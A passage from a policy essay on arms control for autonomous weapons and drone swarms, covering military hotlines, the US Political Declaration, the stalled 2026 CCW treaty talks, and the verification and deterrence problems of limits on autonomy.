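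A forum is also of little use in an emergency if one side stops answering. According to CNAS, China appears to treat military contacts as a reward for American behaviour it approves of, whereas the United States values them most when relations are bad. China has often rebuffed American attempts to restore them, although there had been some progress by early 2024. The ceasefire between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is better evidence that hotlines work, but calls from American officials may have mattered more.

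### Agreements open to all states

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of general principles based partly on Pentagon policies. Horowitz counts sixty endorsements and says the declaration has begun to create shared norms. In 2024, representatives of more than 50 countries met near Washington to discuss how to apply the principles. Breaking Defense describes the effort as a coalition that extends beyond America's longtime allies, and as an alternative to waiting for the United Nations or letting Russia and China take the lead.

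The declaration is not legally binding. It may spread good testing practices among governments that already want them, which could make malfunctions less likely. But there is no public evidence that it has caused any government to change or cancel a weapon. It is also an agreement within an American coalition, so it does not settle how rivals should behave towards each other. The 2024 US-Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons does involve rivals, but it does not cover conventional swarms.

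A treaty would be more demanding. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Their review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was an opportunity to begin treaty negotiations.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, according to the legal news site Jurist. Most of the governments taking part argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

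The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Both positions would leave governments free to keep developing such weapons while they learn what the technology can do. But each government would also decide for itself whether its weapons were safe enough.

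*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes, from a pro-treaty standpoint, how the text changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states would have supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, the text listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night, the majority stopped insisting on a protocol and accepted an "instrument" whose legal force would remain undecided. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate", and reportedly to "prohibitions and restrictions" as well. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3.30 on Saturday morning, the text no longer contained either phrase.

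States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concludes that states wanting such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could then write a stronger treaty, but Russia and the United States would probably not join it.

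Even a strong treaty might do little to prevent escalation, because the debate is mainly about protecting people under the laws of war. Stop Killer Robots, for example, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A ban limited to those weapons could still allow a swarm to attack warships by itself. The Red Cross's demand for "meaningful human control" over the use of force is more relevant to escalation, because it could keep someone able to stop a swarm after its first mistake. Its effect would depend on how states define "meaningful" and whether they would obey the rule once an enemy had jammed their communications.

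### Verification, cheating and deterrence

Many of these remedies face the same difficulty, that a government cannot see inside a rival's weapon. CNAS sorts possible rules by what the other side could check:

| Usually possible to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|
| Where a visible craft is and how it moves | Whether software or a person controls it |
| Whether some kinds of craft carry weapons | When it will fire in self-defence |
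| Its lights, markings and broadcasts | Who owns or operates it |
| Whether it follows the rules for routine encounters | How many craft are in an area |

The list favours rules about behaviour because compliance is easier to observe. Southland can see whether Northland's boats stay 500 metres from its cutter, but not whether they need permission to fire. Even if an inspection showed that they did, Northland could change the software the next day. China may also resist inspections. CNAS reports that China tends to see verification as an advantage for the stronger side, and to want trust before it cooperates.

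How much a rival can gain by cheating depends on the rule. If Northland keeps its boats at a safe distance and Southland does not, Northland loses little and still avoids causing a collision. But if Northland requires human approval for every shot and Southland secretly does not, Northland could lose its whole swarm in a close-range fight. Governments can therefore adopt safe-distance rules unilaterally, as Shugart recommends. Human-approval rules are harder to justify without verification, unless the owner is willing to lose the swarm. Leys's rule that a swarm should absorb the first strike requires the same willingness.

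CNAS warns that an agreement could occasionally make things worse, because in a crisis one side might treat a violation as grounds for escalation. Shugart's proposals would let either side declare its craft exempt at any time from every rule except the ban on nuclear weapons. This makes the rules easier to accept, but if one side announced that its boats in the strait no longer followed them, the other could think it was preparing to attack.

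The most serious drawback may be weaker deterrence. An opponent with good jammers has less reason to fear a swarm that always stops when it loses contact, and so is more likely to attack. CSIS writes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from the experience.

This objection is strong against a permanent ban on autonomous attacks, but weaker against limits that apply until leaders decide a war has begun. It is also compatible with careful testing. CSIS wants the United States to experiment on its own training grounds and study where its systems fail, which would give the directive's reviewers some of the evidence they need.

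CNAS expects governments to abandon limits on autonomy under the pressure of a large war. Limits could still keep an accident from starting such a war, but they would have to hold during the crisis before it, when commanders who expect jamming want permission to order autonomous attacks while they can still reach the swarm. A permission that expired after a few hours would make it less dangerous to decide early, but if the jamming lasted longer, the swarm would stop attacking when its owner still needed it.
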